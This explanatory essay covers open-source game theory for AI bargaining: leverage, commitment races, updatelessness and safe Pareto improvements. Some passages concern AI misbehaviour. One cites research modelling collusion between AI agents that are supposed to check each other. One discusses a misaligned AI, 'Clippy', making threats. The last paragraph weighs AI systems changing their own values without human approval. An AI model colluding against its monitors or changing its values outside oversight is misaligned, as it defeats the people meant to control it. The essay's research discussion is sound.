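The story's biggest assumption is that BobBot can find the negotiation Alice designed and is willing to join it. AliceBot refuses to use Bob's negotiation, so BobBot agrees to use Alice's. If both programs had refused to switch, they would have had no deal, and if both had been willing, they would still have needed a way to decide whose negotiation to use. The equilibrium selection problem is now about which negotiation to use instead of which outcome to pick. That choice affects the terms of the deal, because the equal cap is Alice's rule, not Bob's.

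*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that there is no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to converge on bargaining procedures similar enough to produce compatible demands. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan that even in simple games, people who write their programs without talking to each other first find it hard to make the programs cooperate.

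BobBot must also understand AliceBot without the two programs simulating each other forever. Oesterheld avoids such loops by having each program occasionally cooperate without running the other, so that every chain of simulations eventually ends. BobBot instead reasons about AliceBot's code, but Oesterheld questions how many practical programs anyone can prove things about. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a model of programs that have good beliefs about each other.

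Language models can already supply beliefs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote code that parses an opponent's program and adapts to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters, which infer what the opponent's code means instead of proving it. An interpreter like this might find Alice's negotiation. But BobBot could then only estimate how likely Implementer AliceBot is to do its part, and Bob would have to decide how much risk to accept.

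Full access to the code is a strong assumption too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that players usually have only partial access to each other. For example, they might be able to query an AI model without seeing its weights. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged as successful programs became more common. Duclaux and colleagues use this cooperation to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other, so a designer might want to limit what such agents can see.

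### Leverage from a later game

If Alice has something Bob wants, she can make giving it to him conditional on him treating her well elsewhere. StrivingForLegibility calls this *leverage* and illustrates it with two games. Alice and Bob first play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the two machines, in which giving up $100 gets the other player $200. They then play an Ultimatum Game for $1,000, and a coin flip decides who makes the offer.

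If both cooperated in the first game, Alice considers $500 each fair in the second. If she cooperated and Bob didn't, she lost $100 instead of gaining $100, so she wants $200 in compensation. She then offers Bob $300, or, if he makes the offer, uses probabilistic rejection so that he can't expect more than $300. The table shows the results when Alice cooperates and Bob accepts her terms.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
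|---|---|---|
| Alice, first game | $100 | −$100 |
| Alice, second game | $500 | $700 |
| **Alice, total** | **$600** | **$600** |
| Bob, first game | $100 | $200 |
| Bob, second game | $500 | $300 |
| **Bob, total** | **$600** | **$500** |

If Bob defects, he gains $100 in the first game and loses $200 in the second. If both players follow Alice's policy, each gets $600 and neither can do better by changing policy.

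Alice can deter Bob from defecting even if he doesn't agree that he owes her anything, but she won't be compensated unless he agrees. Suppose Bob defects and still thinks an even split is fair. He accepts Alice's offer of $300 about 71% of the time, and she accepts his offer of $500 about 60% of the time. Averaged over who makes the offer, Bob's total is about $457, well below the $600 he would get by cooperating, and Alice's is only $300.

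The most Alice can take from Bob in the second game is his fair half. Defecting gains him $100, so to deter him his half must be worth at least that much, which means the stakes must be at least $200. At exactly $200 he is indifferent. StrivingForLegibility reaches the same minimum by comparing the whole pot with the $200 that a successful defector receives. To compensate Alice fully, Bob's half must be worth $200, which requires stakes of $400. With $300 at stake, Alice can deter Bob but can't recover her whole loss if he defects anyway.

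Alice also risks losing the full $100 if Bob defects and the second game ends without a deal. *Collateral* removes this risk. It is something both players value, and Alice can take it without Bob's cooperation if he defects. Collateral worth $100 to Alice covers her loss, though it deters Bob only if it is worth more than $100 to him. An escrow service or a smart contract can protect Bob by releasing the collateral to her only if he defects.

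### When only one game takes place

Leverage from a second game can work even if the programs play only one of the two games. Suppose Alice and Bob choose their programs and then flip a coin. On heads, the programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. On tails, they play the $1,000 Ultimatum Game and can read each other's code, so AliceBot can work out what BobBot would have done on heads and demand compensation if it would have defected. Although Bob hasn't taken anything from Alice on tails, he chose his program before the flip, so the prospect of paying compensation gives him a reason to choose one that cooperates.

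Let *p* be the chance that they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If BobBot would cooperate, Alice expects 100*p* + 500(1 − *p*). If it would defect and she would receive an extra amount *D* in the Ultimatum Game, she expects −100*p* + (500 + *D*)(1 − *p*). These are equal when *D* = 200*p*/(1 − *p*). With a fair coin, *D* is $200, as it was when the games came in sequence. As *p* rises, Alice is less likely to collect *D*, so *D* has to be larger.

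A footnote in the post puts the limit of Alice's leverage at *p* = 5/6, where full compensation reaches $1,000, the whole pot. But compensation comes on top of Alice's fair half, so she can take at most another $500. Full compensation is therefore impossible above *p* = 5/7, or about 71%.

Deterrence still works beyond that point. If Alice leaves Bob nothing in the Ultimatum Game, he expects 200*p* from a program that defects and 100*p* + 500(1 − *p*) from one that cooperates, so defecting pays more only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. The footnote's threshold for deterrence is therefore correct, but its reasoning is wrong. The two calculations agree because full compensation is twice what Bob gains by defecting, and the pot is twice his fair share.

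| Chance of the Prisoner's Dilemma | Full compensation | Alice can take | Bob expects if he cooperates | Bob expects if he defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $200 | $200 | $300 | $250 |
| 5/7 | $500 | $500 | $214 | $143 |
| 4/5 | $800 | $500 | $180 | $160 |
| 5/6 | $1,000 | $500 | $167 | $167 |
| 9/10 | $1,800 | $500 | $140 | $180 |

A commenter on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* raised a similar problem about thieves who are rarely caught. The penalty has to make up for all the unpunished thefts, and the thief may be unable to pay it. The commenter also objected that the sequence leaves out power, because its games have a symmetry or structure that makes fairness enforceable. StrivingForLegibility replied that even selfish agents benefit from creating ways to enforce good outcomes, and can agree on equal shares as a compromise. That may be true when the agents have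 comparable power, but in the last row of the table Alice has no way to make a selfish Bob cooperate.

### Peace before trade

StrivingForLegibility extends these ideas to networks of simulated negotiations, in which one agreement can be a condition for discussing the next. For example, peace comes before trade, because selling iron to raiders who will turn it into weapons would be self-defeating. Earlier agreements might also make peace easier to reach by ruling out the most destructive ways of fighting, as the Geneva Conventions do.

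Ideally, the programs should have several ways to meet each condition. Alice could accept any of several peace treaties, just as a browser sends a secure website a list of the encryption methods it supports and lets the site pick one. Before discussing trade, she might require "A or B" and also "C or D", where each letter stands for a commitment. Any logical condition can take this form, and a standard form makes it easier to prove that a program will meet the condition. The conditions must not be circular. If Alice won't discuss A before settling B, or B before settling A, neither discussion can start.

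Random rejection is a poor way to enforce fairness in a peace negotiation. When Alice and Bob are sharing money, a 4% chance of no deal costs them about as much on average as a deal that is 4% smaller. In a peace negotiation, the same chance of no deal could mean a 4% chance of war and the loss of something irreplaceable. StrivingForLegibility suggests that Alice might do better to accept a somewhat unfair peace and treat the difference as a debt to recover in later trade negotiations. She would still refuse any treaty that was morally prohibited.

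This mostly moves random rejection to negotiations where failure does less damage, rather than eliminating it. Alice's claim to compensation in the $1,000 game depended on her willingness to reject Bob's offers. The limits on leverage also apply here. If Bob gains more from an unfair peace than his fair share of later trade is worth, the debt won't deter him.

### Where does the bargaining start?

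Each agreement changes the baseline for the next, because neither side will accept a trade deal that leaves it worse off than peace alone. The order of negotiations can therefore affect who gets what, even if every step looks fair. In the earlier case, Alice gets no value from dollars beyond her first $50, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her $33.33 of the $100 and Bob $66.67. Suppose they instead agree to take $20 each first, then apply the same standard to the remaining $60. Alice can gain at most $30 more and Bob at most $60, so each gets two-thirds of that maximum, which leaves Alice with $40 and Bob with $60. The equal first step moves $6.67 from Bob to Alice, so their designers have reason to disagree about whether to include it.

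The network also needs an initial baseline. StrivingForLegibility proposes starting from what the programs would do if they couldn't read each other's code, partly as a defence against threats. Negotiator AliceBot can ignore any threat made in the simulation and refer BobBot to the code of its Implementer, which won't carry out a deal worse than the baseline. Each later round of negotiation has its own baseline, which gives the same protection. BobBot could still carry out its threat in the real game, but it can't use the threat to get a deal below that baseline.

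Designers can manipulate this baseline if it depends on the code they submit. In the proposed baseline for Chicken, each driver goes Straight with probability 2/3 and gets an expected payoff of 2/3. Suppose Alice changes her program so that it would always go Straight if it couldn't read Bob's. Against Bob's unchanged program, her baseline is still 2/3, but his falls to 1/3. Maximising the product of their gains over the new baselines gives Alice about 1.67 and Bob 1.33, instead of 1.5 each. The change has no downside for Alice, because the programs can read each other and so never play the version in which they can't. The programs could prevent this by calculating the baseline from the game's payoffs alone, but they would then have to agree on which of Chicken's equilibria to use.

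Programs can avoid some of this dispute by looking for *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes in how they bargain that leave none of them worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that these changes do not require the programs to agree on what is fair.

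## Does this approach escape commitment races?

The methods described so far work best when each side responds to the other, but a designer can sometimes do better with a program that doesn't respond at all. In Chicken, a driver who goes Straight while the other Swerves gets 2, the one who Swerves gets 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same action. Suppose Alice has already submitted a program that always goes Straight, and Bob reads it before writing his own. His best reply is to Swerve, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. Bob would like to do the same to her, so each wants to commit first. If both commit to going Straight before seeing the other's program, both get nothing.

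*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general problem for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a threat whenever it expects resisting to be worse, even if someone created its bad options deliberately, so others gain by threatening it. The pressure to commit quickly is strongest when other agents can observe its reasoning, because it then can't bluff. If it keeps thinking, it may discover that another agent has already committed and that its best response is to yield. Ignorance can even be an advantage. If Alice knows nothing about Bob and vows to fight unless she gets her way, and Bob knows about the vow, he has to choose between fighting and surrendering.

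In a board game described in *The Commitment Races problem*, a friend vowed to make Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move, but Kokotajlo did not comply. The stakes could be much higher between AI systems. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both can lock in their demands before either finds out about the other's.

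### Learning without giving in

One proposed remedy is to use *updateless agents*, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning what they now know. Such an agent doesn't need to rush to commit, because it can honour a useful commitment without having made it in advance. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued that this leaves most of the problem unsolved, and StrivingForLegibility disagreed in the comments.

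StrivingForLegibility thinks commitment races result from a design fault, because they arise only where accurate information about other agents hurts the agent that learns it. A well-designed agent can always act as if it hadn't learned something, so it has no reason to avoid learning. If Alice's program finds out that Bob's has committed to Straight, nothing forces it to Swerve. It may even be running inside a simulation that Bob's side is using to predict its reaction, in which case that reaction can still affect what Bob's side commits to.

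StrivingForLegibility's recipe starts with a logical handshake on the best joint policy. In Chicken, this could be the fair coin, which is worth 1.5 to each driver. If the handshake fails, Alice's program maximizes her payoff while holding Bob's expected payoff just below the 1.5 he would have received. This small penalty gives Bob a reason to accept the coin. Other agents should then expect to benefit from studying Alice's program, because it gives the highest payoffs to those who coordinate with it.

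Suppose Bob's program always goes Straight, and Alice's goes Straight with probability *q*. Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 when she Swerves, and both get nothing when they crash. Bob therefore expects 2(1 − *q*), which is below 1.5 when *q* is above 1/4. If *q* is just above 1/4, Alice expects just under 0.75. She would have received 1 by always Swerving, so resisting lowers her expected payoff by about a quarter of a point and Bob's by about half a point.

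Resisting can still be the better policy if enough designers respond to it. Suppose a fraction *r* of the people Alice might face would submit whatever program does best against hers, and the rest would always go Straight. If her program always yields, they all exploit it and she gets 1. If it resists, the first group accepts the coin flip, so she expects 1.5*r* + 0.75(1 − *r*), which is more than 1 when *r* is above one-third.

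A participant in LessWrong's discussion of commitment races argued that brinkmanship is very tempting to anyone who expects to meet agents that weigh only consequences. If the other agents have defences against exploitation, however, brinkmanship wastes resources, starts fights, and may lead others to gang up on the bully.

### When both sides resist

Suppose Alice and Bob both follow the recipe, but Bob thinks a fair outcome would give her 1.2 and him 1.8. Alice's program caps Bob's payoff at 1.5, and Bob's program caps Alice's at 1.2. Even without the penalties, they get at most 2.7 of the 3 available.

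Two programs that have failed to agree on the best outcome still have to agree on this slightly worse one. They could do so with a shared random signal under which Alice wins 30% of the time, Bob wins 60% of the time, and they crash the other 10%. They can't reach 2.7 under these caps by randomising independently.

StrivingForLegibility describes the recipe as a program equilibrium. That is correct if both sides want the fair coin, since neither can gain by submitting a different program. But if they have different standards and each imposes a penalty, the recipe is not an equilibrium, because Bob could gain by accepting Alice's coin and avoiding her penalty. His gain would be tiny, while Alice's payoff would rise from about 1.2 to 1.5. The penalty is meant to encourage this change, but it can only influence a designer who hasn't yet settled on a program.

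Soto agreed that an agent shouldn't always give the best response to what others do, but replied that bargaining power trades off against best-responding. The more readily Alice's program adapts to Bob's, the more Bob can gain by committing first, but a program that adapts less readily will more often end up in conflict with others that won't adapt either. Knowledge of how real agents tend to think can greatly reduce the losses from this trade-off, but Soto thinks no design can remove it for every set of beliefs an agent might start with.

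Soto also asked why Alice would still want to go Straight after learning that Bob will. StrivingForLegibility answered that choosing a decision theory is itself a strategic move. If Alice chooses one that always yields to a committed opponent, Bob's best response is to commit and make that obvious. Soto agreed that this perspective was important, but saw no reason why sticking to one's own notion of fairness should persuade the other side to adopt it. The other side could make a further move and punish any notion of fairness too far from its own. For example, Bob's program might hold Alice to 0.8 unless she accepts his standard, under which she gets 1.2. Whether she should accept depends on her prior beliefs about Bob. She does better to accept if she expects him to stand firm, but may do better to resist if she expects that to make him give way.

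They disagreed about updatelessness for a similar reason. StrivingForLegibility wants a decision theory under which information never harms an agent. Soto thinks this requires complete updatelessness, in which an agent's prior beliefs permanently fix its policy. That policy looks best given those beliefs, but they will omit much of what matters in a complicated world, especially one containing other agents. According to the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, updateless agents would probably perform worse on average in such a world.

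StrivingForLegibility replied that an updateless agent can keep looking for better policies as it gets more time to think, and can adopt an ordinary learning agent's policy if that looks best. But the agent's prior still determines what looks best. Soto thinks a prior has to stop taking in information long before it has enough to justify a permanent commitment.

The handshake is vulnerable too, because looking for one requires thinking about the other program. Soto pointed out that an agent may refuse to do this if it expects that doing so would weaken its bargaining power. Handshakes can still succeed if all agents think the search is safe enough, or if the possible gains are large enough to justify the risk.

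### The advantage of not responding

DiGiovanni had already identified a gap in this kind of proposal in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), which examined the policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers with some probability. This policy solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or the other side chooses its own policy in response. But Alice adopts it so that her demands won't depend on Bob's. She can't be confident that he hasn't reasoned the same way and made an unfair demand that doesn't depend on hers.

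Updatelessness doesn't remove this incentive. If both agents ignore each other's demands to protect their bargaining power, they are back to choosing simultaneously in Chicken. Suppose each thinks the other has a 60% chance of Swerving. Each expects 1.2 from going Straight and 0.4 from Swerving, so both go Straight and get nothing. Each has made the best choice given its beliefs, but the beliefs are incompatible.

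Conditional commitments may not prevent commitment races, because an agent may still prefer to commit without looking at the other's program. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni considers a case in which Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before submitting his own. Alice might write her program to demand more if he looks, since looking suggests that he intends to adapt. In Chicken, if Bob looks and then yields to a program committed to Straight, he gets 1. If he commits to Straight without looking, he gets 2 when Alice yields and 0 when she doesn't, so he prefers this if he thinks she will yield more than half the time.

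Bob could instead submit a program without looking, but have it lower its demand whenever the two demands clash. Alice then has a reason to demand more from any program with that feature. If Bob anticipates this, he may leave the feature out. Players can use conditional commitments to avoid conflict, but also to exploit each other's efforts to avoid it.

StrivingForLegibility is right that learning about a commitment doesn't oblige anyone to yield to it. If Alice's program can verify that Bob's demands would be the same whether or not he looked, it gains nothing by penalizing him for looking. DiGiovanni grants that a clause about whether Bob adapts would be more robust than one about whether he looked. But if Alice can detect only that he looked, she may penalize him for learning something he would have ignored. Access to source code doesn't fully solve this, because the code shows how a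 program responds to its opponent but not what the designer knew when writing it. Designers can therefore still have a reason to avoid information, even if avoiding it wouldn't help their programs.

The author's diagnosis also explains some commitment races better than others. DiGiovanni agrees that updatelessness can prevent foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent that hadn't considered another impartial standard. A commenter similarly suggested to Kokotajlo that agents could commit only to a procedure in which they agree on a model of the world when they meet and then apply a bargaining solution such as Nash's. This would let them think first, but they would still have to decide which solutions to accept. But an agent that commits because it expects the other side to yield isn't necessarily reasoning badly, and sometimes the other side will yield.

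The recipe therefore gives opponents who respond to it a reason not to bully, but it can't ensure that they respond. DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more kinds of agents will accept fair ones. He thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but that people who argue they are bound to do so are overconfident.

### Making a clash less costly

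If demands may clash anyway, the programs can at least agree to make the consequences less severe. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed doing this through safe Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off however the original bargaining would have gone. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could keep their demands but hold a lottery instead, with each having the same chance of getting the territory as in the war.

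*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) achieves this with *renegotiation programs*. Each contains a default program, which bargains as its designer originally intended. If the two defaults would produce a wasteful outcome, each renegotiation program lists alternatives it would accept, all at least as good for both players as the default outcome. If the lists overlap, the programs carry out a shared outcome, chosen so that no other outcome on both lists is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

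Suppose both defaults always go Straight in Chicken. If Alice's list contains only her best outcome and Bob's contains only his, they still crash. But Alice can safely add every outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and her at least 1. Bob gets 1 even if he surrenders completely, so these additions don't reward him for holding out. If Bob extends his list in the same way, both lists include the outcome where each gets 1. They can use a shared signal to get this result on average, with each driver winning a third of the time and both crashing the remaining third.

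More generally, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that renegotiation can guarantee each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. They call this set of payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*. The value of the guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé (2024) considers two nations dividing territory worth 100, where war leaves each with −50. The guarantee raises each nation's minimum payoff from −50 to zero. When Alice and Bob are dividing $100 and get nothing without a deal, the guarantee is worthless, because a player's worst efficient outcome, surrendering the whole $100, also leaves that player with nothing.

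Renegotiation can also reduce how much an agent loses by resisting a bully. Suppose Alice's default is StrivingForLegibility's recipe and Bob's default is to always go Straight, so that their expected payoffs are about 0.75 and 1.5. If both extend their lists as before, their payoffs become 1 and 1.5. Alice now gets as much as she would have by yielding, while Bob still gets no more than his fair share. This works only if Bob's program renegotiates too, even though doing so leaves his payoff unchanged.

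DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the general guarantee can't be any stronger. Each player may believe that the other will eventually accept almost any terms, and so refuse terms that are much better for the other. Even if they renegotiate repeatedly and must improve the outcome in every round, they may choose such small improvements that they end up barely above the minimum.

### Will both sides renegotiate?

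The guarantee assumes that the players know all the payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can make credible conditional commitments. It also assumes that indifferent players will renegotiate, and that neither player expects the other to punish it for listing more acceptable outcomes. This last assumption seems reasonable if the other player gains nothing by punishing.

However, the published method offers Alice's fallback to any program that uses the same general kind of renegotiation, even one that responds to the offer by becoming more demanding. Bob therefore has little to lose by being aggressive, which makes punishment more plausible. The mathematical result still follows from its assumptions, but the assumption about punishment becomes harder to accept. Offering the fallback only if Bob doesn't become more demanding would probably fix this, though DiGiovanni still wants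 to confirm that it works formally.

A fallback may also encourage larger demands, because it makes conflict less harmful. DiGiovanni's 2023 essay illustrates this with an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy expects Friendly to back down rather than risk a terrible conflict. If Clippy agreed to a procedure that made conflict milder, Friendly would have less reason to back down, so Clippy refuses.

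Friendly could address this by making the same demands whether or not Clippy takes part, a property known as *participation independence* in DiGiovanni's agenda. But Clippy has to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose. Some researchers also want a stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, under which Friendly's demands must be the same as if it had known beforehand that Clippy would refuse. If Friendly demands 60% whatever Clippy does, but would have demanded 50% had it known that Clippy would refuse, it meets only the first condition. Researchers have not settled whether the second is necessary.

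In 2026, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied arrangements in which players use the result of a substitute "token game" to decide the outcome of the real one. DiGiovanni has found that the argument for renegotiation doesn't seem to require players to commit independently, but this work is unpublished and needs further checking.

*Taboo "equilibrium"* questions a more basic assumption, that bargainers will play a Nash equilibrium. To do so, they normally have to predict each other correctly, but they can have a reason to commit before they have enough information to make those predictions. DiGiovanni therefore wants researchers to ask what AI systems would believe about each other and which commitments would look best given those beliefs.

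One objection is that advanced AIs could learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that earlier encounters may have had much lower stakes, and that the other AI's beliefs may have changed since then. Another objection is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks this would work only within groups of agents that reason very similarly, and that there could be several such groups.

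DiGiovanni also warns against explaining a commitment by saying that an agent doesn't want to be exploited or wants to punish unfairness. Such explanations need to show why the agent expects to benefit from the commitment. In the Chicken example, resisting is better for Alice if more than a third of opponents would respond to it, but she can't infer from the payoffs alone whether that many would.

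The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned that people or early AI systems could rule out safe Pareto improvements before anyone needs them. One such improvement is a *surrogate goal*, which an AI adopts so that threats will target something its designers don't mind losing. A developer could accidentally prevent this by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, because in a crisis there might be no human available to approve the change. The organisation plans to test whether current models make or recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni reports that the models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even when given substantial background material.
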